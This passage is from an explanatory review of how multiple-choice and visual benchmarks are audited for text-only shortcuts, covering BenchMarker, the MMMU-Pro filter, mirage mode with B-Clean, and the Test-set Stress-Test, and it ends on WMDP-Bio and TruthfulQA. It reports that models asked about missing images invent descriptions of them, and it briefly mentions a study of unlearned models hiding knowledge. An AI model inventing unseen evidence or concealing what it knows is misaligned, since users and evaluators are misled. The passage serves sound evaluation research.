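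The same doubt applies to the 83%. A model might choose an option because of a shallow cue and then invent a question to fit it. The invented question will often resemble the original if the option is right, because both questions then have the same answer and alternatives, but seldom if the option is wrong. Some of the difference between 83% and 9% would therefore appear even if guessing the question had no influence on the choice.

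The 2024 experiment is better evidence on this point. The models had to write a question before giving their final answer, and replacing that question with a random one usually lowered accuracy. This shows that models can use a question they have inferred, but not how often they do so when they aren't asked to.

### BenchMarker: comparing the inferred question with the real one

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned question inference into an automatic audit. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer an item from its options alone, then guess the missing question. A language model judge compares the guess with the real question. The audit flags a shortcut if the readers find the right answer but infer a question with a different meaning. It uses a majority vote to reduce the influence of any one reader.

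One item asks what belongs in a recycling bin: used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates or leftover medicine. A reader that picks the soda can and guesses that the missing question was "Which can you drink?" has probably found a shortcut. If it guesses a question about recycling, the audit treats its correct answer as legitimate.

To validate the judge, the researchers labelled by hand whether the inferred and real questions matched for 271 items. GPT-5, the judge they chose, agreed with these labels 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "not flawed". Its F1 score was 0.75, and its Cohen's kappa was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators agreed on 84% of a sample of 50, so GPT-5 agreed with a human about as often as a second human did. The figures imply that roughly three quarters of the mismatches GPT-5 reported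 were real, and that it found roughly three quarters of the real ones. A judge as weak as Qwen-3 4B, which agreed with the human labels only 42% of the time, would have made the audit unreliable.

The first column of figures shows the vote's accuracy without the question. The others show the share of all items that the audit flagged, first with the vote and then with each reader alone.

| Benchmark | Right without the question | Flagged by vote | GPT-5 alone | Claude 4.5 Sonnet alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone |
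|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 55% | 6% | 9% | 15% | 5% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% | 12% | 16% | 10% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% | 31% | 21% | 12% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% | 12% | 17% | 13% |

On ARC, readers had worked out the question in nearly nine tenths of their successes, according to the audit. Excluding such successes produced an even steeper fall on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, from 83% to 6%. The choice of reader still matters, even among three of the strongest models of 2025. On HellaSwag, an auditor using GPT-5 alone would flag more than twice as many items as one using Gemini.

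The validation covers only the comparison of the two questions, and a mismatch is an imperfect sign of a shortcut. A reader may use the fact that spiders do not eat grass to eliminate an option, and find the right answer without identifying the question. BenchMarker would flag that item even though the reader relied on biology. The opposite error is also possible, because the readers guess the question after choosing an answer. A reader that chose the soda can because it was the only drink might then guess a question about recycling, and the audit would miss the shortcut.

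Balepur and colleagues also gave ten models the complete items from 12 benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy was 81% on items that the readers had solved without the question and 70% on the rest. But accuracy was 73% on items flagged as shortcuts and 77% on unflagged items, and removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of the ten models. If models routinely used these shortcuts when they had the question, we would expect higher scores on the flagged items. SuperGPQA was the only benchmark with that pattern, with 53% accuracy on flagged items and 47% on the others. It also had the lowest scores, which fits the idea that models rely on the options mainly when the question is too hard for them.

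## MMMU-Pro: questions that passed a text-only filter and that later models answer without the image

MMMU-Pro is a visual benchmark derived from MMMU, a set of about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, with images such as charts, maps and chemical structures. Before release, it was filtered to remove questions that text-only models could answer without the images.

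Some MMMU questions can be answered without their image. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng et al., 2024) gives the example of a question about a cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, an American farmers' organisation. The question asks which group supported the Grange most strongly. Anyone who knows what the Grange was can choose "Western farmers" without seeing the cartoon. Another question asks for the labels of five stages in a virus's infection of a bacterium, and only one option lists the stages in the order they happen. Llama 3 70B, which cannot process images, answered both correctly.

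### How the filter worked

Yue and colleagues used four open text-only models as readers: Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, Yi-1.5 34B and Mixtral 8x22B. Each model answered every question ten times without images, and had to give an answer even if it responded that the image was necessary. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times. The researchers excluded every question that at least three of the four models could answer, then drew 1,800 from the rest, 60 per subject.

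This rule rarely removes a question because of lucky guesses. If a model guesses at random among four options on each of ten tries, it has about a 2% chance of being right six or more times, and the chance that three of four models do this is about 3 in 100,000. Even if each model repeats its first guess on all ten tries, luck removes only 5% of the questions.

Because the filter is this cautious, many questions with a usable shortcut can stay in the benchmark. For example, a question passes if two models answer it correctly all ten times and the other two answer it correctly five times out of ten, even though 30 of the 40 answers are correct.

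Yue and colleagues found that text-only models could still answer some of the remaining questions, often from hints in the options. Human experts, with help from GPT-4o, therefore increased the number of options from four to as many as ten. They also dropped another 70 questions, which left 1,730. Random guessing gets 24.9% right with the original options and 12.8% with the new ones, which is above 10% because some questions have fewer than ten options. A bar chart in the paper shows that the accuracy of the four filter models fell after the filtering and again after the options were added.

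MMMU-Pro also includes a second copy of each question as a screenshot or photo that contains the question text. A model's official score is the average of its scores on the ten-option version and the screenshot version. An auditor cannot remove the image from the screenshot version without also removing the question, but a model could still read the question and ignore the rest of the picture.

Current models come close to human experts on MMMU-Pro. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol with tools as the top scorer at 84.6%, and Yue and colleagues estimate that the best human experts would get 85.4%.

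### Later models without the images

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues gave newer models the MMMU-Pro questions without the images. Random guessing among four options would get about 430 of the 1,730 questions right.

| Model | Right without images | With images | Share of accuracy kept | Share of advantage over 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 829 (47.9%) | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
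| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 858 (49.6%) | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 772 (44.6%) | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

Across six image and video benchmarks and four models (these three and Claude Opus 4.5), Asadi and colleagues found that models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. This ratio gives credit for guessing. For example, one of the six benchmarks, a radiology benchmark called VQA-RAD, has only yes/no questions, so a model with 70% accuracy could flip a coin instead and still keep 71% of it. The last column of the table corrects for guessing and shows models keeping a smaller share, a third to a half of their advantage over guessing. That is still a lot for questions selected for needing their images.

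It is not certain which version of MMMU-Pro these figures come from. Asadi and colleagues describe it as a four-option benchmark, but their with-image score for Gemini 3 Pro is identical to Google's published score, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, which also notes that some leaderboards use four options and others use the official format. If the with-image scores came from a harder version than the scores without images, the shares in the table are too high.

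However, the result does not depend on the four-option format. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* tested nine open vision models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on the ten-option questions. Without the images, the models lost only 35% of their accuracy on average. They averaged about 40% with the images, so they must have scored roughly 26% without them, about twice the chance level.

### Greater ability or contamination

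The newer models may know more than the filter models did, which would let them answer more questions like the one about the Grange. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU's validation set without images. They attribute most of the success to knowledge from pretraining, because a smaller model gained little from training on the test set's own text. They also compared three sizes of the vision model LLaVA-OneVision and found that using a larger language model inside it raised its MMMU score more than showing it the images did.

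Yue and colleagues used GPT-4o to write options for MMMU-Pro, so a stronger reader than their four filter models was already available, as ELMo was when SWAG was filtered with simple stylistic models. The same weakness can affect newer benchmarks. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports no sizeable group of text-solvable questions in its benchmark, but its blind test covered only open models because running the proprietary ones would have cost too much.

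Ability cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without them. The same was true on the two other benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues give counts, MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). Perhaps Gemini 3 Pro more often detected that the image was missing and declined to answer, but they do not report refusals by model.

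Contamination is also possible, because MMMU's questions came from existing exams and textbooks and both benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen some answers in training. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM without images when the prompt named the benchmark. They take this as a sign that models have learned the structure of the datasets and some leaked test items. But a model can also infer from a name like "MicroVQA" that the missing picture probably came from a microscope, which would help even if it had never seen the benchmark.

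Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that memorisation explains the smaller part of models' accuracy without images. In *VMMU* (2025), models averaged 51% on a Vietnamese benchmark without seeing the images. The paper attributes 78% of Gemini 3 Pro's blind responses to subject knowledge and elimination of options. When the model claimed to remember a question, it was right only 54% of the time. This classification relies on what the model wrote, and a model can use a memorised answer without mentioning it. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions. The models gave 11,102 correct answers with images and 6,570 without, so they kept 59% of their accuracy. Some of the 6,570 must have been lucky guesses, but the models are less likely to have memorised these questions because they had only recently appeared in this form.

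Questions in a Korean counterpart of MMMU are harder to answer without the images. In *KMMMU* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.2% to 20.4% without them, and GPT-5 Mini from 21.3% to 9.8%. Both kept a little under half of their accuracy. Strong readers' accuracy without images therefore varies across exam-style benchmarks, and it depends on how the questions are written as well as on which model reads them.

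Greater knowledge is the most likely main reason that later models can answer MMMU-Pro questions without the image, with an unknown contribution from contamination. An auditor could estimate that contribution by writing new questions in the same style and comparing models' scores without images on the old and new questions.

### How the prompt changes the reader

Asadi and colleagues did not tell the models that the images were missing. They reused the prompt from the test with images, naming the dataset, asking for an answer "based on the provided image(s)" and requiring exactly one choice. They call this setup mirage mode because models often describe a picture that does not exist. When asked to identify the tissue in a missing microscope slide image, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

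For comparison, they ran GPT-5.1 in what they call guess mode, adding two sentences to the prompt that told the model the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. Its accuracy fell on MMMU-Pro, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better in mirage mode in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in guess mode in five, and equally well in two. If the prompt made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 5 would occur about once in a thousand times.

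So the same model was a weaker reader when it was told that the image was missing. An auditor who used only guess mode would underestimate how many questions GPT-5.1 can answer from the text. According to Asadi and colleagues, MicroVQA's builders had used guessing without images to find and remove language shortcuts. In mirage mode, GPT-5.1 still answered 456 of the benchmark's 1,042 questions correctly, or 44%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options.

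Asadi and colleagues infer that the two prompts put the model into different modes. They suggest that it reasons cautiously from what the question states in guess mode, but also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that people cannot easily spot in mirage mode. Some datasets certainly contain such patterns, since a small text-only model that the team trained on chest X-ray questions beat radiologists on a held-out test. But there are simpler explanations for the drop. Inventing a typical picture may help the model work out which answer is typical, much as inferring the missing question helped in choices-only tests. The guess prompt was also contradictory, with an instruction to answer based on the image followed by a statement that there was none. Only GPT-5.1 was tested with both prompts, so other models might react differently.

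The prompt may explain part of what the MMMU-Pro filter missed, because Yue and colleagues told the models to answer despite the missing image, which was closer to guess mode. It is hard to say how large a part, because the filter models could not process images at all and nobody seems to have run GPT-5.1 through the filter's full procedure of ten tries per question.

Refusals and blank answers can distort a blind score even more than a cautious prompt does. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models 4,751 visual questions without the images, and GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of them. It also returned nothing for 38% when the images were included, so not all the blanks can be sensible refusals. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, by contrast, models mentioned the missing image in only 9.2% of their blind responses.

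### B-Clean and the questions it removes by luck

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for removing compromised questions from an existing benchmark. Each model being compared first answers the questions in mirage mode. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right and test all the models on the remainder, this time with images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed 75% of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions, leaving 428.

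A single lucky guess by a single model is enough to delete a question. If a question has n options, a guesser gets it wrong with probability 1 − 1/n, and m independent guessers all get it wrong with probability (1 − 1/n)^m. The share of questions that luck alone removes is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/n)^m

| Guessers | Four options | Five options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 10% |
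| 3 | 58% | 49% | 27% |
| 5 | 76% | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 94% | 89% | 65% |

If three models guessed independently at random, a filter that drops every question at least one of them answers correctly would remove about 58% of a flawless four-option benchmark. A loss of 75% is therefore much less alarming than it sounds.

We can roughly separate luck from real success in the MMMU-Pro result. Suppose that a model either knows the answer from the text or guesses among four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 49.6% then implies that it knew 33% of the answers. Suppose also that the other two models knew only answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro knew. All three would have to guess on the remaining 67% of the questions, and at least one would guess correctly on 58% of those, or 39% of the benchmark. Together with the 33%, this predicts that 72% of the questions would be deleted, close to the actual 75%. On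 these assumptions, B-Clean deleted more questions because of lucky guesses than because a model knew the answer. Real models do not guess independently, and shared preferences for certain options would reduce the number of lucky deletions. Lucky deletions would also be much less common with ten options.

Adding a model to the comparison can only increase the number of deletions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* applied the same "any model" rule to its five readers and flagged 46.1% of the questions. Leaving out one model lowered this to between 38.3% and 45.6%, depending on the model. Fewer than half of those questions were multiple choice, so lucky guesses probably had less influence there.

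Other rules require agreement between models. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question if the average score of many models without the image is at least two thirds. With three models and one try each, at least two must answer correctly, so random guessing would remove only 15.6% of four-option questions. As with MMMU-Pro, the drawback is that a question stays in if only the strongest reader can answer it without the image.

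Testing each question several times would let an auditor delete questions based on a single strong reader's answers without losing so many to lucky guesses. In his audit of the judges' exam, Ovcharov showed the model each item eight times with the options in random order and rejected the item if the model was right at least five times. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold on 2.7% of items. If B-Clean applied this test to each of three models and deleted every question on which any of them reached the threshold, lucky guesses would cause the deletion of about 8% of a four-option benchmark instead of 58%.

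### What the cleaned scores mean

The scores on the 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions are good evidence that the models use the images. Without the image, all three models had answered all of these questions wrong. With it, GPT-5.1 got 67.1% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would have scored zero. The high blind scores therefore show that models can answer many questions in the full benchmark without the image, not that they ignore the image when they have it.

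Asadi and colleagues also point out that cleaning changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, but this is weaker evidence. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on both, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. Those two models were only one or two points apart on the cleaned sets, which have 428 and 514 questions, so the new order could easily be due to chance.

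Scores fell most on MicroVQA. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full benchmark but 15.4% on the 240 questions that remained after cleaning, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. The selection of questions can by itself produce a score this low, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the images hurt the model.

A question is among the 240 only if GPT-5.1's blind answer was wrong. Suppose that the image tells the model nothing, and that on a share r of the questions it repeats its blind answer. It is then certain to be wrong on those. On the rest it guesses afresh and has a one-in-five chance, so its expected accuracy is

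(1 − r)/5

With r = 0.23, this comes to 15.4%. A model that repeated its earlier answer on about a quarter of the questions and got no information from the images would therefore match GPT-5.1's score. The same effect pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 below chance on the exam items that Ovcharov had filtered with it. Chance variation may also have lowered GPT-5.1's score, which corresponds to 37 correct answers out of 240. Guessing would average 48, with a standard deviation of about six. The two Gemini models' scores, 22.1% and 23.2%, are indistinguishable from guessing.

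The steep fall does not show that GPT-5.1's original 61.5% came mostly from text. Cleaning removes questions that a model could answer from the text alone, even if it could also answer them from the image, and questions answerable both ways are likely to be easier. The remaining questions may be too hard for the models even with the image, or may have wrong answer keys. When a key is wrong, models that give the right answer are marked wrong, so the question is kept.

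Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of models that took no part in the cleaning. Such a model may be able to answer many of the remaining questions without the images, as GPT-5.6 did with half of the items that had passed the filter with Haiku. Even a model without this ability has an advantage, because the cleaning did not remove the questions that it would get right by luck. By guessing, it would score 20% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is higher than GPT-5.1's score.

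To include a new model fairly, an auditor has to run it without images, delete the questions it gets right and recalculate every other model's score on the remaining questions. If the new model only guessed among four options, this procedure would remove another 107 of the 428 MMMU-Pro questions, leaving 321.

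## VSI-Bench and MMStar: a prompted model and a trained model disagree

MMMU-Pro was tested without its images by prompting models, not by training them on the benchmark. A prompted model can use only what it learned earlier, so it can miss patterns specific to one dataset. VSI-Bench, a set of 5,130 questions about videos of indoor spaces, contains many such patterns.

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench to test whether models can remember the layout of a space they have seen on video. The questions ask, for example, how many cabinets a room contains or how far the keyboard is from the TV. Human annotators wrote the route-planning questions, and a program generated the others by filling templates with measurements from 3D scans.

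About half the questions are multiple choice. The other 2,640 ask for a number, and near misses get partial credit. If the right value is y and the model answers ŷ, its relative error is |ŷ − y| / y. The score, called mean relative accuracy, is the fraction of ten tolerances (50%, 45% and so on down to 5%) that are larger than the error. If a model answers 2 when the right count is 3, its error is 33%. Four of the tolerances are larger than that, so the answer scores 0.4.

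### How the Test-set Stress-Test works

Brown and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should train a model on their own test set before releasing it. Their audit, the Test-set Stress-Test, has five steps:

1. Split the test questions at random into five parts, called folds.
2. Fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a text-only model with seven billion parameters, on four of the folds, including the right answers but no images.
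3. Score it on the fifth fold.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth one, so that every question gets a score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Subtract the score of the same model without any training.

The result is the gain from training:

Δ_TsT = trained score − untrained score

The subtraction separates two ways of answering without the image. A model that learned in pretraining how tall refrigerators are can use that knowledge without further training, so the knowledge raises the untrained score. Patterns specific to the test set raise only the trained score.

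The separation is imperfect because training also teaches the model how to format its answers. On CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave such answers chance-level credit and found a gain of 13.1 points from training. The gain would have been 18.4 points if they had marked those answers wrong.

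### The same score before training, a different one after

MMStar's builders had already dropped questions that language models could answer without the image, then reviewed the rest by hand, so it served as a control on which the audit should find few shortcuts. For multiple-choice questions, the table shows the average probability, in percent, that Qwen2-7B gave to the right option.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
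|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | 21.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

An auditor who only prompted Qwen2-7B would have reached the same verdict on MMStar and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, because the model scored 24.2 on the first and 25.5 on the second. After training, the model improved a lot on VSI-Bench but only a little on MMStar.

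The contrast between the benchmarks is somewhat smaller than the two gains suggest. *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilt VSI-Bench with corrected answers, puts random guessing at 36.1% on the original's direction questions, presumably because some have fewer than four options. Guessing would then get roughly 29% over all the multiple-choice questions. The untrained reader scored below that, so three or four of the 13.6 points it gained from training only brought it up to chance. The trained reader was about 10 points above chance on VSI-Bench and 4.5 on MMStar.

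MMMU shows the opposite disagreement. Training Qwen2-7B on it produced no gain, but GPT-4o scored 52.3% blind, far above the 34.0% it got on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Brown and colleagues attribute the MMMU score mainly to pretraining. An auditor who looked only at the gain from training would have passed MMMU, and one who relied on prompting could easily have passed VSI-Bench.

Giving LLaVA-OneVision a larger language model raised its blind scores on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench. So an auditor who tried to strengthen a reader for VSI-Bench just by choosing a bigger model would probably have kept getting a clean verdict.

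The −0.7 for MMMU is less reliable than it looks, because training on MMMU added 5.4 points when Brown and colleagues counted how often the model's top choice was right. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the untrained model gives the right option a probability of 35% and a wrong one 40%. After training, it gives the right option 34% and each of the others 22%. The model now gets the question right, even though the probability of the right answer has fallen. MMMU also has only 847 multiple-choice questions, which left fewer than 700 for training in each round. A reader trained on more examples might find more shortcuts, and Brown and colleagues call a small gain a lower bound.

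### Patterns in the questions

According to *ReVSI*, 53% of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2, and always answering 2 scores about 62. The score is higher than 53 because answering 2 earns partial credit of 0.4 when the correct answer is 3. The answer 2 is so common because the builders left out objects that occur only once in a scene, and most of the remaining objects come in pairs.

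CV-Bench has similar regularities. In its questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are closer in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42.

We can estimate how much of the trained reader's gain on VSI-Bench came from crude patterns like the frequent answer 2. *ReVSI* lists the scores for always giving the most frequent answer to each type of numerical question: 62.1 for counts, 32.0 for distances, 29.9 for object sizes and 33.1 for room sizes. Weighted by the number of questions of each type, these scores average about 38. The reader's score rose from 24 to 46, so learning four frequent answers could account for about 14 of the 22 points it gained, while the remaining roughly 8 points require finer patterns.

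Typical object sizes are one of them. Brown and colleagues also ran their audit with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It has no pretraining and uses hand-made features, such as the average size of each type of object in the training folds. It scored 61.4 on object sizes, about twice the score from always giving the most frequent answer, and nearly all of its success came from the average-size feature. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench measure 90.4 cm on average with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate their size closely without seeing them. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, and the same method fails on them.

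A model could also have learned the size of a dishwasher in pretraining, but prompted readers differ in whether they use such knowledge. *ReVSI* asked several models for object sizes while showing them a completely black video. InternVL3.5-8B scored 50.3, compared with 65.0 on the real videos. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.3 on the real videos but only 0.7 on the black ones, probably because it would not state a size for something it could not see. An auditor using Qwen3-VL would report that the questions need the video, while one using InternVL3.5 would report that most of the score is available without it.

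### Does training on the answers exaggerate the shortcut?

Models scored on a benchmark normally never see its correct answers, not even those to other questions. The Test-set Stress-Test might therefore measure something that a model could exploit only by cheating.

Information could leak between questions about the same room. If a training fold contains the order in which a chair and a lamp appear, a model could use it to answer another question about the same video. Brown and colleagues repeated the audit with all questions about a scene in the same fold. The language model's gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, averaged over both question formats. The random forest's score fell further, from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because it did worse on questions about the order of appearance.

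Stronger evidence comes from a model that trained on no test answers. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other scenes and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them, with the videos. Fine-tuning raised its score on VSI-Bench from 25.9 to 44.7 when it was tested without the videos. This 18.8-point gain is about as large as the one in the stress test. With the videos, its score rose by 20.4 points, which someone who saw only that number might have taken for better spatial reasoning.

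Models that other teams trained for spatial tasks behave much the same way. Cambrian-S, one such video model, scored 46.9 on VSI-Bench without any video. *ReVSI* found that these models gain much less on the rebuilt questions than on the originals. For example, fine-tuning raised VST-7B's counting score on VSI-Bench from 36.8 to 72.0, but on *ReVSI* the fine-tuned model scored 35.4 and its base model 36.9.

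*ReVSI* also removed every frame that showed the object to be counted, so that the right answer was zero. GPT-5.2 answered zero 74.0% of the time, while none of the six fine-tuned models did so more than 8.1% of the time. The test is a little unfair to the fine-tuned models, because the count is always at least two in questions generated the way VSI-Bench's were, and they may have learned that zero is never right. That would still be a bias learned from the dataset that overrides what the video shows.

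The objection is stronger for models without such training. Five general-purpose models that Brown and colleagues tested without video scored between 25.9 and 32.5, below the 34.0 a model would get by giving the most frequent answers. The trained reader's 42.7 therefore overstates how much these models exploit shortcuts. It is a reasonable estimate for models trained on similar questions, and developers have an obvious incentive to train them that way.

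### A text-only model that beat radiology residents

The objection does not apply to *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which has a separate training set. The dataset contains about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. GPT-4o wrote the questions and options from radiologists' reports, without seeing the X-rays. Medical experts reviewed samples for clinical quality and agreement with the images, but a question can pass both checks and still be answerable from its text alone.

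Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's training questions without the X-rays. On the held-out test set, it outscored all the frontier multimodal models in their comparison, which were given the X-rays, and beat the average of the human readers by more than 10 points. Qwen2.5-3B was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in pretraining.

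Asadi and colleagues call the human readers radiologists, but Pal and colleagues describe them as three radiology residents, who scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on a sample of 200 cases. Practising specialists might have done better. The comparison with humans matters less than the fact that a text-only model can score above 80% on questions about X-rays.

It probably did so by using both medical knowledge and artifacts. Some findings are much more common than others, and a model can learn their frequencies from the training questions. GPT-4o may also phrase right and wrong options differently. The experiment does not separate the two, but the distinction matters little to an auditor who wants to know whether the X-ray is necessary.

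The result also casts doubt on a prompted reader's verdict that a benchmark has no shortcuts. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) presents questions about CT and MRI scans, finds that text-only scores are close to random guessing, and concludes that most of the questions cannot be solved without the image. For instance, the medical model MedGemma-4B nearly always chose "no pathology seen" when it had no scan. But this default behavior may be quite different from what a model could learn from thousands of the questions, and Qwen2-7B's score on VSI-Bench looked just as reassuring before training.

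Benchmark builders can rule out some text shortcuts in advance. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked whether each of 13 findings was present, using 50 X-rays with the finding and 50 without it. Because the question is worded the same way for both sets, no text-only reader can beat 50% accuracy, however long it trains.

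The same study also had questions without this balance, on which a text-only reader could score well just by tending to answer "yes". The text-only model MedGemma-27B scored 91.8% on 452 questions in which the finding was always present. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of all the questions about whether a finding was present, and a program that always answers "yes" would have scored 100% on those 452.

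### Different readers flag different questions

The stress test also scores each question, which helps a designer decide which questions to rewrite or remove. These scores depend on the reader model much more than the overall verdict does.

Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, and ranked VSI-Bench's questions by how much training improved the score on each. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The two top-1,000 lists shared 59.7% of their questions. Unrelated lists would have shared about 21%, so the overlap is well above chance, but about four in ten of the questions a designer would look at first still depend on which model is used.

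Part of that disagreement comes from the training rather than the choice of model. When Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B twice with different settings, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 and the overlap was 70.9%.

The language model and the random forest overlapped far less in the questions they removed. Brown and colleagues removed 200 questions with the language model and 1,000 with the random forest. Only 68 questions were in both sets, out of 1,132 in at least one, an overlap of 0.060. The unequal set sizes exaggerate the disagreement, because they limit the overlap to at most 0.20. When each model removed 200 questions, the overlap was 0.050, or about 19 shared questions, compared with about eight expected from random selection.

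The two readers differ most on questions about object size, where the random forest removed 31.2% of the questions and the language model removed 0.4%. This may be because the random forest's ranking uses its full score on each question, while the language model's ranking uses only the improvement from training. If the language model could already estimate the length of a bed before training, training would have improved its answer very little, so the question would have ranked low.

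The size of the benchmark-level gain also depends on how the audit is run. The project page, *Test-Set Stress-Test (TsT)*, still shows the gains from the first version of the work, from November 2025, which were 31.4 points on VSI-Bench, 33.3 on CV-Bench and 8.6 on MMMU. The 2026 revision reports 17.9, 13.1 and −0.7. In both versions, the two benchmarks built from templates show far larger gains than MMMU, and that contrast is more reliable than any single number.

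### Removing questions, and the random-removal control

Brown and colleagues also released a pruned benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased. They wrote filters by hand for each type of question, for example to remove questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their category. The filters deleted 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

They judged the result by the gap between a model's scores with and without the video. A wider gap means that the remaining questions depend more on the video. But removing more than half of the questions could change the gap by itself, so they compared it with the gap after deleting the same number at random. The table shows the results for the LLaVA-Video model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 similar questions.

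| Questions removed | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4 |
| 54%, at random | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| 54%, by the random forest's scores within each question type | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| 54%, by the hand-written filters | 16.7 |

The random control rules out the smaller test set as the cause of the wider gap, but the pruned benchmark also has a different mix of tasks, which could explain it. The hand-written filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty direction questions and only 2.3% of the easy ones. The random forest is better evidence on this point, because one version of its selection removed the same share of every question type and the gap still widened to 14.1.

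The method has to be applied within question types, though. When Brown and colleagues used the random forest to select from all numerical questions together and all multiple-choice questions together, removing 19.5% of the benchmark left the gap at 12.4. The benefit of pruning also depends on the model being tested. With the hand-written filters, the gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S but by only half a point for LLaVA-Video before fine-tuning, because a model that never learned the patterns loses little when they are removed.

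On MMMU, pruning did no better than removing questions at random. Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions on which training had helped most, and the gap for LLaVA-OneVision-7B went from 6.7 to 7.5. In 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8. This result fits the finding that MMMU has few learnable patterns, but supports it only weakly, because pruning VSI-Bench did not widen the same model's gap.

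Some shortcuts survive in VSI-Bench-Debiased. Fine-tuning on the 10,000 similar questions still raised LLaVA-Video's blind score on it by 11.7 points, from 20.3 to 32.0. *SIMS-V* (2025) trained LLaVA-Video on simulated scenes designed to resemble VSI-Bench, found a gain of 7.7 points on VSI-Bench-Debiased, and took this as confirmation of genuine visual reasoning. But that gain could come entirely from the text. To support its claim, *SIMS-V* would also have to test the fine-tuned model on VSI-Bench-Debiased without the videos and find a much smaller gain.

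## WMDP-Bio and TruthfulQA: cleaned safety benchmarks and the readers that cleaned them

Researchers have also pruned two safety benchmarks. The readers were three large language models for WMDP-Bio and, for TruthfulQA, a classifier whose only inputs are six features of an answer's style.

WMDP-Bio is a set of 1,273 four-option questions on biology related to biological weapons. Researchers mainly use it to test unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. A low score is supposed to mean that the hazardous knowledge is gone. Researchers still used it this way in 2026. *Unlearners Can Lie*, for example, adds "I don't know" as a fifth option and checks whether a model keeps its answer when asked again. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* points out that the questions cover only general, textbook-like knowledge,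 so even a sound score would be weak evidence of practical laboratory skill.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and the false answer is that watermelons grow in your stomach.

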